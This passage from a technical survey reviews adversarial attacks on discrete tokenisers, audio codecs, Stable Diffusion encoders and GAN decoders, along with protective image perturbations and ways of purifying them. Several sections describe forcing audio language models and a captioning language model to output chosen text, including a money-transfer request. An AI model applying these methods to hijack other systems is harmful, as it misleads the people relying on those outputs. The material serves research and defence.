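where $\mathrm{sg}$ marks a term that backpropagation treats as a constant. In the forward pass $h$ cancels and $z$ is the chosen code. In the backward pass only the first $h$ has a derivative, so the gradient computed at the code is applied to $h$ unchanged.

That gradient is the gradient of a model without a quantiser, and it can point the wrong way. Suppose the attacker wants to maximise the loss $(z_1 - 0.5)^2$, where $z_1$ is the first coordinate of $z$. The loss is 0.25 at $A$ and 2.25 at $B$, so the attacker should aim for $B$. But the slope at $A$ is −1, so gradient ascent moves $h$ left, away from the boundary, and the model looks robust because the token never changes.

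Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, found signs of this problem when they passed recordings through neural audio codecs before Whisper, a speech recogniser, transcribed them. These codecs use a series of codebooks, each quantising the error left by the previous one. An attacker who ignored the codec and changed the waveform by at most 0.001 caused word error rates of 9% to 11% on three codecs. An attacker who computed gradients through the codec with the straight-through estimator, and was allowed changes up to five times as large, reached only about 7%. Knowing about the codec should not make an attacker weaker, so the gradient is probably the cause.

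Their alternative replaces the nearest code during the attack with a weighted average of all codes:

$$\tilde z = \sum_k w_k e_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\exp(-\lVert h - e_k \rVert^2/\tau)}{\sum_l \exp(-\lVert h - e_l \rVert^2/\tau)}.$$

With a temperature $\tau$ of 1, the weights in the two-code example are 0.69 for $A$ and 0.31 for $B$. The weighted average is $(0.62, 0)$, where the loss rises to the right, so the gradient now points towards $B$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the weight on $B$ is about 0.0003, and the gradient is weak, pointing left again. Prescott and colleagues lowered $\tau$ gradually from about 1 to 0.1, and this attack caused substantially more errors than the straight-through attack when the codec used a small or moderate number of codebooks. They did not tune the schedule for each codec, so a stronger attack may exist.

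The straight-through estimator can work. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) perturbed a neural codec's latent vectors, bypassing its quantiser, and used the estimator to pass gradients through ordinary Opus compression. At moderate bitrates, the attack made audio language models output a chosen text in 85.5% of cases.

### The label-free attack

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) apply the untargeted latent-space attack to tokenisers in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*. They measure the squared distance before quantisation and sum it over all $T$ vectors. The attack needs no labels, no codebook and no access to the model that uses the tokens. They compare it with end-to-end attacks, which maximise the loss of the whole system and pass the gradient through the quantiser with the straight-through estimator.

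FuseLIP embeds images and text together using TiTok's tokens. At a budget of 2/255, the end-to-end attacks cut its average accuracy over two classification and two retrieval tasks from 77.3% to 4.0%. They also cut UniTok's average over three classification datasets from 84.1% to zero. A flawed gradient would not undermine these results, because an input that fools the model is harmful however the attacker found it.

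On Imagenette, a dataset of ten easily distinguished object classes, the label-free attack was nearly as effective as the end-to-end attack against classifiers built on TiTok, FlexTok and UniTok, except at small budgets. The gap was much wider on FuseLIP. At 2/255, the label-free attack left 70.5% of pictures correctly classified, apparently with the original tokeniser, while the end-to-end attack left 2.6%. An evaluator who used only the label-free attack would have thought FuseLIP fairly robust at that budget.

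The attack was also weaker when it measured the distance between the chosen codes instead of the vectors before quantisation. At 4/255, it left 49.0% of FuseLIP's answers correct, compared with 37.6%. The gradient of a distance depends on the two vectors being compared. Until a token changes to a different code, its distance from the original code is zero, so it gives the attacker no direction in which to move. This conflicts with Bhagwatkar and colleagues' statement that the gradient is the same in both cases and that only the choice of the best perturbation differs.

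The targeted version minimises the distance between the image's vectors and those of another picture. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried it on a captioning model that combines UniTok with a 7-billion-parameter language model, using a budget of 4/255 and 2,000 steps. They did not run the language model during the attack. A photograph of a train received a caption about a panda in a zoo, and a police officer on a motorcycle was described as a cyclist near the Eiffel Tower. These examples are hand-picked, and no success rate is given. The attack could control the subject of the caption but not its wording. When they also used gradients from the language model, they made it output exact sentences, including a request to transfer money to an account, similar to the payment request that Kos and colleagues imagined in 2017.

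### Changed tokens and changed meaning

The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of an attack's success. On FuseLIP at 4/255, even label-free attacks that failed to change the answer changed about 125 of the 128 tokens. Many codes have nearly the same meaning, and a vector that has just crossed a boundary usually gets a neighbouring code.

Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, tested this explanation on X-rays, retinal photographs and pictures of skin lesions. One attack pushed every vector across its nearest boundary and kept pushing. A control attack stopped rewarding movement once the token had changed. They then trained a simple classifier to diagnose disease from the chosen codes. The table gives the classifier's AUC at a budget of 2/255. An AUC of 1 means sick and healthy cases are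 ranked perfectly, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Distances are comparable only within a row.

| Tokeniser | Tokens changed, control → full attack | Distance moved, control → full attack | AUC, no attack | AUC, control → full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedITok, trained on medical images | 99% → 99% | 21.6 → 50.2 | 0.919 | 0.868 → 0.239 |
| UniTok | 99% → 99% | 11.3 → 22.8 | 0.907 | 0.886 → 0.721 |
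| LlamaGen VQ-16 | 97% → 98% | 35.9 → 75.3 | 0.863 | 0.864 → 0.836 |

Loughzali and colleagues conclude that the distance beyond the boundary causes the harm. The MedITok results fit this well, but on VQ-16 the distance also doubled and the diagnosis was barely affected. VQ-16 rescales vectors to a common length before comparing them with its codes, while the attack used the unscaled vectors. Some of the distance the attack moved the vectors may therefore only have made them longer, which cannot change a token.

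Speech tokens behave similarly. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, attacked the vectors of several speech encoders at once and changed 99.9% of one tokeniser's tokens. Random noise of equal energy changed 56%. Yet the noise gave a recogniser built on another encoder a word error rate of only 10%, compared with 193% for the attack. (The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.)

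The harm also depends on how the tokens are used. Bhagwatkar and colleagues decoded images after 2,500 steps of the label-free attack and judged the results by eye. TiTok's reconstructions were the most distorted, UniTok's were less so, and FlexTok's still showed recognisable subjects. All three tokenisers were about equally vulnerable when used for classification, so the difference arises in how the decoders use the tokens or in which details the tokens keep. Bhagwatkar and colleagues don't identify the cause.

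An end-to-end attack on UniTok's classification had the reverse effect, changing the label while the decoded picture still resembled the original. Kos and colleagues had seen a similar mismatch between label and decoded picture with their classifier on latent vectors.

Loughzali and colleagues measured the split by diagnosing from the decoded picture as well as from the tokens. An attack on the decoded-picture diagnosis drove its AUC to 0.005 or less on all four tokenisers they tested, but left the AUC of the token diagnosis at 0.74 to 0.78. The label-free attack left the decoded-picture diagnosis at 0.85 or above. The image classifier they used failed just as completely when they attacked it without a tokeniser. The near-zero AUC therefore shows that the tokenisers fail to remove a harmful perturbation, but it is little evidence that they are unusually fragile.

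### Fine-tuning the encoder

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also used their attack for training, much as Cemgil and colleagues did for their smooth encoders. Here the encoder learns to keep its output for the attacked picture close to the original encoder's output for the clean one:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert h_i^{\theta}(x+\delta) - h_i^{\mathrm{orig}}(x) \rVert^2.$$

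Comparing with the original encoder prevents the trivial solution of giving every picture the same vectors. It also preserves the meaning of the tokens, so the codebook and all models that use the tokens can stay unchanged. Quantisation makes this easier because the new vector only has to fall in the same code's region. One pass through ImageNet gave the following average accuracies under end-to-end attack.

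| Budget in fine-tuning | FuseLIP: clean / 2/255 / 4/255 | UniTok: clean / 2/255 / 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 77.3% / 4.0% / 0.6% | 84.1% / 0% / 0% |
| 4/255 | 74.6% / 52.1% / 27.0% | 82.4% / 60.3% / 36.0% |
| 8/255 | 72.2% / 55.2% / 38.3% | 77.8% / 65.1% / 50.1% |
| 12/255 | 68.1% / 55.3% / 40.0% | 72.8% / 61.8% / 51.5% |
| 16/255 | 63.5% / 52.6% / 40.6% | 66.7% / 58.7% / 49.3% |

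A fine-tuning budget of 8/255 looks like a reasonable compromise, because beyond it clean accuracy keeps falling and robustness hardly improves. Clean accuracy falls more than average on difficult tasks. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, UniTok's fell from 67.3% to 58.3% at 8/255 and to 42.3% at 16/255. In visual question answering, fine-tuning at 8/255 lowered average clean accuracy from 66.9% to 59.1% but raised accuracy under a 2/255 attack from 10.0% to 47.1%.

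Adversarial training of a whole TiTok classifier gave better results on its own task, but with the resulting tokeniser, FuseLIP's clean accuracy on one retrieval task fell to 15.2%, compared with 60.4% after label-free fine-tuning. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Another likely cause is that the adversarial training also changed the codebook, while FuseLIP had been trained with the old one.

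Only the end-to-end attacks fairly measure the robustness of the fine-tuned tokenisers. With UniTok fine-tuned at 4/255, the label-free attack at the same budget left ImageNet accuracy at 62.5%, while the end-to-end attack reduced it to 10.5%. The label-free attack still had a usable gradient, because at 16/255 it reduced accuracy to 0.8%. But fine-tuning had minimised the distance that this attack maximises, and some smaller movements could still change the answer. On a smaller version of FuseLIP fine-tuned at 4/255, the label-free attack changed almost no tokens at that budget. The end-to-end attack must have changed tokens, because it cut the same model's Imagenette accuracy from 86.2% to 28.4%.

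The end-to-end figures may be too favourable, given what Prescott and colleagues found about the straight-through estimator. This is less of a concern for classification, because those attacks came from AutoAttack, a standard collection that includes one gradient-free method. The retrieval and question-answering tests used only gradient-based attacks, so repeating them with the softmax average would be a useful check.

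Loughzali and colleagues got a much worse result from a similar defence. Their fine-tuned encoders resisted the attack used in training, but a straight-through attack on the diagnosis made from the decoded images reduced the AUC to about zero on every tokeniser with a learned codebook. They fine-tuned on only 128 images, and the classifier behind the decoder was already fragile, so this result doesn't refute the gains on ImageNet.

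For speech, Zhang and colleagues trained a tokeniser on noisy recordings and then fine-tuned it on 2,000 attacked recordings. A small language model that recognises spoken commands from the tokeniser's vectors scored 92.7 on clean speech and 77.9 under attack. With StableToken, an earlier tokeniser designed to withstand noise, the scores were 96.7 and 35.0. However, the language model read the vectors before quantisation, and the attacker optimised the perturbations on other encoders. The result therefore shows resistance to transferred perturbations, and an attacker with the new tokeniser's weights could well do more damage.

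## Stable Diffusion's encoder and protective image perturbations

Stable Diffusion is an openly released image generator, and the people who perturb pictures to attack it are usually the pictures' owners, whereas those who attack codecs or tokenisers this way usually mean harm. Anyone who downloads a photograph can use the generator to move the people in it to a wedding, and anyone with a few of a painter's works can train it to imitate the painter. Owners add a faint perturbation before publishing, hoping to make such editing or imitation fail.

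An easily misled encoder therefore helps the picture's owner, who needs protection. But the owner must choose a perturbation before publishing the picture, and the forger can choose the software afterwards.

### A denoiser between encoder and decoder

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which puts a third network between the encoder and decoder of a VAE. In version 1, the encoder compresses a colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels, or 786,432 numbers, into 16,384 latent numbers. (Shaar and colleagues use the same autoencoder to craft attacks on classifiers.) The third network, the denoiser, works only on latent vectors. During training, a program mixes a picture's latent vector $z_0$ with normal noise $\varepsilon$:

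$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon.$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the timestep $t$ rises to 1,000, so later timesteps are noisier. The denoiser $\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t)$ learns to predict the noise from the mixture and a text prompt.

To generate a picture, Stable Diffusion starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise at a time and decodes the result. To edit an existing picture, it encodes the picture, adds noise to the latent vector up to an intermediate timestep and denoises from there. A later timestep preserves less of the original and gives the prompt more influence. To imitate a person or a style, a forger encodes a few pictures and fine-tunes the model on them before generating new ones. Both kinds of misuse, editing and fine-tuning, therefore run the protected picture through the encoder.

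### From the encoder alone to the whole editing process

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, proposed two versions of a protection called PhotoGuard. The simpler version is a targeted latent-space attack:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert E(x+\delta) - z_{\mathrm{targ}} \rVert^2,$$

where $z_{\mathrm{targ}}$ can be the latent vector of a plain grey image. The other version is an output-space attack on the whole editing process $f$:

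$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert f(x+\delta) - x_{\mathrm{targ}} \rVert^2.$$

The diffusion attack's gradient passes through the decoder, every denoising step and the encoder. Computing it needed more memory than a 40 GB graphics card has, so Salman and colleagues ran only a few denoising steps when they computed it.

They measured protection by comparing 60 edits of protected pictures with edits of the originals. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of two sets of images and is 0 when those statistics match. Good protection means a high FID and a low similarity score (SSIM) between the two sets of edits.

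| Perturbation tested by Salman and colleagues | FID | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same strength | 82.6 | 0.75 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 |
| Attack on the whole editing process | 167.6 | 0.50 |

Random noise scored an FID of 82.6 even though the paper reports that it left the edits almost identical. An FID computed from so few pictures is far from zero in any case, so only the differences between the rows mean much. The two attacks also disrupted the edits differently. When the prompt asked for two men at a wedding, the encoder attack spoiled the picture but still left men in wedding suits, while the attack on the whole process removed the suits too.

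AdvDM, another method from 2023, increases the denoiser's prediction error:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon} \lVert \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t) - \varepsilon \rVert^2, \qquad z_0 = E(x+\delta).$$

Each update uses a random timestep and random noise, so the gradient passes through the denoiser only once. With $J_\theta$ for the denoiser's Jacobian, it is

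$$2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; J_E^\top J_\theta^\top \big(\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t) - \varepsilon\big).$$

*Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (Xue, Liang et al., 2023) drops $J_\theta$ from this product, so the denoiser only has to run forwards. Backpropagation treats the denoiser as the identity, up to a timestep-dependent weight, much as the straight-through estimator treats a quantiser. The paper reports that this halves memory use and doubles the speed without weakening the protection.

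They also point out that $J_\theta$ is poorly conditioned when there is little noise. A constructed example with two latent coordinates shows why. Suppose the first coordinate varies between pictures with mean 0 and variance 1, and the second is always 0. The best denoiser then multiplies the first coordinate of $z_t$ by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ and the second by $1/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. If $1-\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$, these factors are 0.1 and 10, and the condition number is 100. If $1-\bar\alpha_t = 0.99$, they are 0.995 and 1.005, and $J_\theta$ is nearly the identity. Dropping $J_\theta$ therefore changes little at late timesteps and removes a severe distortion at early ones.

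*VOID* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of its own protection method with that of 24 others. It also compares the time and memory that six of them need. Every method ran for 1,000 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The FIDs are averages over five datasets and six ways of editing or fine-tuning. Random noise had an FID of 14.

| Method tested by Qiu and colleagues | Gradient passes through | Minutes | Memory | FID |
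|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, whole process | decoder, several denoising steps, encoder | 14.4 | 33.1 GB | 28 |
| Smooth, a denoising-loss method that favours late timesteps | denoiser once, encoder | 3.5 | 8.6 GB | 113 |
| Score distillation | encoder | 2.6 | 9.8 GB | 42 |

The shorter gradient took less time than Smooth but no less memory, so the claimed halving may depend on the implementation. AdvDM, whose gradient includes $J_\theta$, scored 47, slightly better than score distillation. The gradient that needed the most computation gave the weakest protection in the table, although Salman and colleagues had found it the stronger of their two gradients. Xue and colleagues note that an owner has to know the editing procedure to use this gradient. A perturbation computed for one procedure may not suit six others.

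### Is the encoder the weak part?

Xue and colleagues argue that all these methods work by misleading the encoder, including those designed to mislead the denoiser. For their most direct evidence, they encoded protected pictures and decoded them without any denoising. The results had the same faults as the edits, with garish colours for AdvDM and traces of the target image for PhotoGuard. The latent vector was evidently damaged before any denoising.

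Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization*, that a protected picture's latent vector does not accurately represent even the protected picture, so decoding it gives a visibly different picture.

Xue and colleagues also compared the largest change in any latent value with the largest change in any pixel. With both spaces on a common scale, the latent change was up to ten times larger. This seems to conflict with the findings of Qiu and colleagues, who measured a Lipschitz constant of 0.67 for the encoder's mean in Stable Diffusion v1 and concluded that the encoder weakens perturbations.

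The two results are compatible if the constant refers to Euclidean length. The latent vector has 48 times fewer numbers than the picture, so if a change keeps 0.67 of its length, the root-mean-square change per latent number can be $0.67 \times \sqrt{48}$, or about 4.6, times that per pixel value. The largest change to a single latent number can be greater still.

Even so, 0.67 is probably too low to be an upper limit. The encoder takes pixel values from −1 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 allows changes of up to 0.063. If 0.67 were the limit, the mean could move by at most $4.7 \times 0.063$, or 0.29 per latent number, compared with a typical spread of about 1. Yet Qiu and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.65 between latent vectors with and without the older protections. A similarity that low requires a shift of at least 0.76 times the vector's length. The constant looks more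 like a typical sensitivity, which a well-aimed perturbation can exceed.

Xue and colleagues found that minimising the denoising error also protects a picture, which fits their argument. Minimising the error should make the denoiser's task easier, but the edits come out blurred. In the two-coordinate example, the expected error is smallest when the first coordinate equals its average over all pictures, and an average of many pictures is a blur. Maximising the error pushes the latent vector away from the average instead. In both cases, the edit suffers because the latent vector has moved, regardless of how well the denoiser works.

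A more demanding test changes the latent vector directly, bypassing the encoder. Xue and colleagues did this with the denoising loss and a budget of 0.5 per latent number, nearly ten times their pixel budget. The denoiser still predicted the noise reasonably well, and they concluded that it is robust. However, they also describe the gradient through the denoiser as weak and unstable, so the attack could have failed because of gradient masking. Repeating the test without $J_\theta$, or with the gradient averaged over many noise draws, would help distinguish robustness from gradient masking.

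Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, ran a similar control for fine-tuning. They adapted Anti-DreamBooth, which protects portraits from imitation, to alter latent vectors instead of pixels, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the altered vectors. The images decoded from these vectors had an unexpected change of style, and the fine-tuned model reproduced that style with little further damage. The researchers concluded that attacks become much weaker without the encoder's gradient.

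This control is confounded because Yang and colleagues limited the change to 16/255, or 0.063, per latent number, whereas an attack on the pixels can move latent numbers much further. The attack on latent vectors therefore lost both the encoder's gradient and its amplification. Xue and colleagues partly address this problem by using a budget of 0.5, but they judged noise predictions, not fine-tuned models. A fair comparison would first measure how far a pixel attack moves the latent vector and then allow the direct attack the same distance. Yang and colleagues also present only example images as evidence, without scores.

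Diffusion models that work directly on pixels have no encoder to attack. *Pixel is a Barrier* (2024) compares them with latent diffusion models and concludes that diffusion models are "more adversarially robust than we think". Yang and colleagues attacked a pixel-space denoiser with 150 steps on each of 200 pictures. The perturbation hardly changed the activations in the first half of the network. It changed them considerably in the middle of the second half, but the difference shrank again towards the output. They suspect it shrank because some connections carry early activations, which the perturbation barely affected, directly to late layers.

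The evidence makes it likely that most of the damage arises in the encoder, but this does not mean an owner should ignore the denoiser. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, Smooth, which uses the denoising loss, scored an average FID of 161 against editing. Mist, which combines that loss with a latent target, scored 48, and Glaze, which targets only the encoder, scored 49. The order reversed against fine-tuning, with 66 for Smooth, 143 for Mist and 139 for Glaze. All three perturbations affect the picture through the same encoder, but their objectives determine where they push the latent vector.

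### The variance branch

Most protections target the encoder's mean, not its standard deviation. Qiu and colleagues measured the sensitivity of both outputs in five encoders.

| Encoder | Lipschitz constant, mean | Lipschitz constant, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 | 0.67 | 5.59 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | 0.88 | 12.76 |
| Stable Diffusion v3 | 0.63 | 6.10 |
| SDXL | 0.86 | 3.95 |
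| SDXL, EQ-VAE version | 0.87 | 3.91 |

Their method, VOID, therefore maximises the sum of the standard deviations:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_j \sigma_j(x+\delta).$$

The latent vector is sampled at random, so a larger $\sigma$ adds noise that obscures the mean $\mu$. A second term in VOID's objective reduces the prompt's influence on the denoiser. VOID also restricts the perturbation to the half of the image where people are least likely to notice it.

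VOID reportedly scored an average FID of 365, compared with 113 for the best earlier method, and the edits looked like pure noise. In a separate test of VOID's components, the variance term alone scored 366 and the complete method scored 344. The prompt term therefore did not make the basic protection stronger, though it helped when the forger used a different model.

High sensitivity alone doesn't show that the variance matters, because $\sigma$ could grow a hundredfold and still be tiny compared with the mean. With a constant of 5.59, the same estimate used for the mean gives a root-mean-square rise in $\sigma$ of at most $5.59 \times \sqrt{48} \times 0.063$, or 2.4. A rise of 2.4 is large compared with a typical spread of 1, and would ruin a picture that the program encoded and immediately decoded.

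Editing shrinks the latent vector and adds much more noise of its own. At timestep 700, which Qiu and colleagues used for most of their editing tests, it multiplies the latent vector by about 0.2. The extra noise then has a standard deviation of $0.2 \times 2.4 = 0.48$, compared with 0.98 for the noise that editing always adds. Together they come to 1.09, 12% more than the denoiser normally has to remove. This could well degrade an edit, but it hardly explains a picture of pure noise. At timestep 900, where even less of the latent vector remains, VOID's FID was still 306.

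So it is plausible that $\sigma$ rises far beyond what the measured constant suggests, or that the perturbation also damages the mean $\mu$. The constant for $\mu$ is evidently too low for adversarial perturbations, and the constant for $\sigma$ may be too. The two outputs also share almost all their layers, so a perturbation that raises $\sigma$ is likely to move $\mu$ as well. Measuring $\sigma$ and $\mu$ separately before and after the attack would show how much each contributes.

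Qiu and colleagues instead argue that VOID survives strong editing and older methods don't because added noise washes out the older perturbations, which are scaled by only 0.2 at timestep 700. But the formula for $z_t$ multiplies the picture's latent vector by the same 0.2, so the perturbation does not shrink relative to the picture. Protection also becomes harder to measure at late timesteps, because the edit then depends mostly on the prompt. Smooth's FID fell from 124 at timestep 700 to 7 at timestep 900, where a forger would keep little of the original even without protection.

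Qiu and colleagues also tested a forger who adapts the whole model, including the encoder, to the protected picture. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID was 247 and the results were too blurred to use. When the forger also pulled the encoder's output towards a standard normal distribution, FID fell to 219. This is a lenient test, because a standard deviation of 1 is already as wide as the usual spread of the latent values. Training also made no progress for more than 70 steps, which they attribute to unstable gradients. But the protected picture looks almost the same as the original, so it still contains the information a forger wants.

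### Protection after purification

Every protective perturbation has to leave the visible content intact, so any process that redraws that content and discards the rest can remove the protection. Researchers call this purification.

The first results came within months of PhotoGuard, when *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) found that ordinary JPEG compression could undo the encoder attack, so a forger could again edit the picture and keep its subject. Hönig and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple processing, such as adding noise or enlarging the picture, weakens Glaze and Mist, according to *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026).

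Zhao and colleagues tested six protections, including PhotoGuard, AdvDM and score distillation, on 2,100 edits. They purified the protected pictures using a generator with a different architecture from the one the owner had used to make the perturbation. After purification, the edits were 3 to 6 decibels closer to edits of the unprotected originals (a 29% to 50% drop in root-mean-square error), and FID fell by 50% to 70%.

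They attribute this to a difference between classifiers and generators. A perturbation that does not transfer to another classifier still remains in the picture, whereas a generator that the perturbation does not affect erases it when redrawing the picture. The forger can then use the clean picture with the model the owner wanted to protect against. Xu and colleagues likewise report consistently bypassing current protections by restoring the match between picture and latent vector. They assume the forger knows the generator's weights but not the protection method.

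Some protection may survive weaker purification. Yang and colleagues purified protected portraits with a diffusion model, a technique other researchers first developed to clean images before classification, and then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the results. For portraits protected with Anti-DreamBooth, FID fell from 125 after 10 rounds of purification to 77 after 40, compared with 37 for unprotected, unpurified portraits. The gap between 77 and 37 overstates the remaining protection if purification itself damages the portraits. Running unprotected portraits through the same 40 rounds would show by how much.

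Yang and colleagues' own method, AntiPure, attacks the purifier instead of Stable Diffusion. Its FID rose from 54 after 10 rounds of purification to 78 after 40. A face recogniser gave the generated faces an average similarity of 0.60 to the real person, compared with 0.64 for Anti-DreamBooth and 0.69 without protection. The person therefore remains recognisable, and Yang and colleagues aim only to create flaws that show people the picture is fake. They also assume that the owner has the purifier's weights.

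VOID seems to be more durable. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, the most effective countermeasure lowered its FID from 299 to 113 for one editing method and from 417 to 163 for fine-tuning. But some figures for the comparison methods look wrong. Adding Gaussian noise lowers all six FIDs for Smooth and for ACE, the strongest earlier method against fine-tuning, by exactly 10.00. Six separate measurements are unlikely to change by the same amount to two decimals. An independent team should repeat the comparison before owners rely on it.

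### Glaze and Nightshade

Glaze and Nightshade are the methods designed most specifically for artists. Glaze changes a painting so that a model trained on it learns the wrong style. Nightshade is meant to poison a model's training data so that prompts for a particular subject give wrong results. Qiu and colleagues classify both as attacks on the encoder. The table shows their FIDs on WikiArt, a collection of paintings. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, and SDEdit edits an image by adding noise to its latent vector and then removing it.

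| Perturbation | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | SDEdit | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 27 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Glaze | 221 | 228 | 15 | 64 |
| Nightshade | 233 | 227 | 16 | 67 |
| VOID | 403 | 408 | 326 | 368 |

Both methods still strongly disrupted fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in these tests, which suits their purpose, but did little against SDEdit. This is probably because fine-tuning uses the misleading latent vectors as training data, while SDEdit at a late timestep replaces most of the latent vector with new content. All methods had the same budget and number of steps, so the figures may not match those of the released programs with their own settings. Disrupting fine-tuning on a few pictures also differs from Nightshade's intended use, which is poisoning a large training set.

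The table applies only when the forger does not process the paintings first. Hönig and colleagues' result for Glaze suggests that even simple processing weakens this protection. Zhao and colleagues describe LightShed, a program that learns the typical pattern a protection method leaves behind and subtracts it. Learning the pattern is easier when the protection tool is widely available, because anyone can use it to produce as many examples as they need. An artist who uses Glaze or Nightshade today can therefore expect to hinder careless imitators more than determined ones.

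### Another encoder, or no access to one

A perturbation that an owner computes on Stable Diffusion 1.5 must also work on whatever model the forger uses. Qiu and colleagues found that VOID lost almost none of its effect when transferred to Stable Diffusion 2.1, DreamShaper and a latent consistency model, a faster variant. They describe these models as differing in their text encoders, fine-tuning and distillation. None of these differences concerns the image encoder, which matters most here.

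FLUX, a newer family of latent diffusion models with its own encoders, is a harder test:

| Perturbation made on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | FID on FLUX.1 Kontext | FID on FLUX.2 Klein |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8 | 11 |
| ACE | 12 | 7 |
| Smooth | 28 | 20 |
| VOID | 105 | 87 |

ACE was about as effective as random noise. VOID still shifted colours and distorted content, but the edits no longer collapsed into noise. VOID's FID was only about a third of the roughly 300 to 320 it reached for edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same dataset.

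For many current editors, an image's owner can't compute a gradient. *MIRAGE* (2026) notes that users can reach most of the strongest image editors only through an online interface, without access to the weights. The owner then has to rely on a perturbation transferring from an open model, even if the closed editor is just as vulnerable to one made with its own gradient. The companies that develop image generators do have these gradients, and Salman and colleagues proposed in 2023 that these companies, rather than individual users, should carry out and support the protection of pictures.

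## Searching a decoder's input space for adversarial images

A decoder search changes the latent vector directly until a classifier $f$ misclassifies the decoded picture. Someone protecting a photograph instead changes its pixels and relies on the encoder to turn that change into a harmful latent vector. A decoder search needs no encoder, and early attackers often used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which has none. Its decoder, called the generator, is trained to turn random vectors into pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

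A pixel attack on a handwritten digit can change 784 grey values independently, and the added change usually looks like noise. A search over a generator's 64 latent numbers can only reach images the generator can produce. It may thicken a stroke or tilt the digit, which changes the pixels far more than the usual limit on pixel changes allows but still looks like handwriting. The search can also gradually turn a 5 into a 3, and the attack then fails because 3 is the correct label.

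### A budget for latent steps

A small latent step $\Delta z$ changes the picture by approximately

$$\Delta x \approx J_D(z)\,\Delta z,$$

so the decoder's singular values determine how visible the step is. Suppose a decoder of MNIST digits stretches one latent direction by a factor of 40 and another by 0.5. A step of length 0.1 in the sensitive direction changes the picture by 4, a root mean square of 0.14 per pixel, which is easy to see. In the insensitive direction, the same step changes it by 0.05, or 0.002 per pixel.

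*LatentStealth* (Li, Geng et al., 2025) uses this approximation to attack models that estimate a person's pose from a photograph. It shows that the shortest latent step that changes the estimate by a given amount lies along the top singular direction of the Jacobian of the decoder and pose model combined. But the attack starts with random latent noise, which rarely points in that direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random step typically has 1/64 of its length along any particular direction.

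Li and colleagues then refine the perturbation on the pixels, because they consider repeated gradients through the decoder to take too much compute. One reason they give is that the decoder's Jacobian is very large, but backpropagation doesn't need to build that matrix. Each gradient takes only about as much compute as a few runs of the decoder, although the total over hundreds of steps is still large.

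Latent distance also depends on the arbitrary scale of the latent coordinates, so a limit on this distance chosen for one generator means little for another. Even within one generator, staying within the limit does not guarantee that the image keeps its meaning.

### The first searches with GANs

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, made latent distance the quantity to minimise:

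$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \lVert z - I(x) \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(D(z)) \ne f(x).$$

Here $I$ is an inverter, a network trained to map images back to the latent vectors of a GAN. It supplies the starting point for the search, which uses no gradient. The program draws 5,000 random latent vectors near that point, decodes them and checks whether any of the resulting images changes the classifier's prediction. If none does, it widens the search radius by 0.01 and tries again. A version that starts with a wide radius and narrows it was about four times faster.

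Because this method needs only the classifier's predictions, it works on random forests, whose output is constant almost everywhere and so has no useful gradient. It also works on text, because it makes small changes to a latent vector instead of to the words, which are discrete. Zhao and colleagues tested Google Translate with it in October 2017 and found that the German translation of "People sitting in a living room eating" omitted one of the two verbs.

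On MNIST, the average latent distance to an adversarial image was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.5% accuracy and 1.61 for a neural network with 98.7%. Distance also rose with accuracy across 80 other classifiers, so "Generating Natural Adversarial Examples" proposes using it to evaluate models without labelled data. However, random sampling gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, and this bound can be loose in 64 dimensions. The inverter's errors also affect the measured distance, since the search starts from the generator's version of the picture.

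A more basic problem is that the nearest image that changes an accurate classifier's output may really show a different digit. In a small survey, people thought that 88% of the images that fooled the random forest looked handwritten, but only 71% of those that fooled the neural network. On photographs, the search changed a classifier's output from "church" to "tower" partly by turning a tree into a tower. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that large latent changes can alter the true class.

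*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* addresses this with a generator that also takes a class label $y$ as input. The search follows the gradient of

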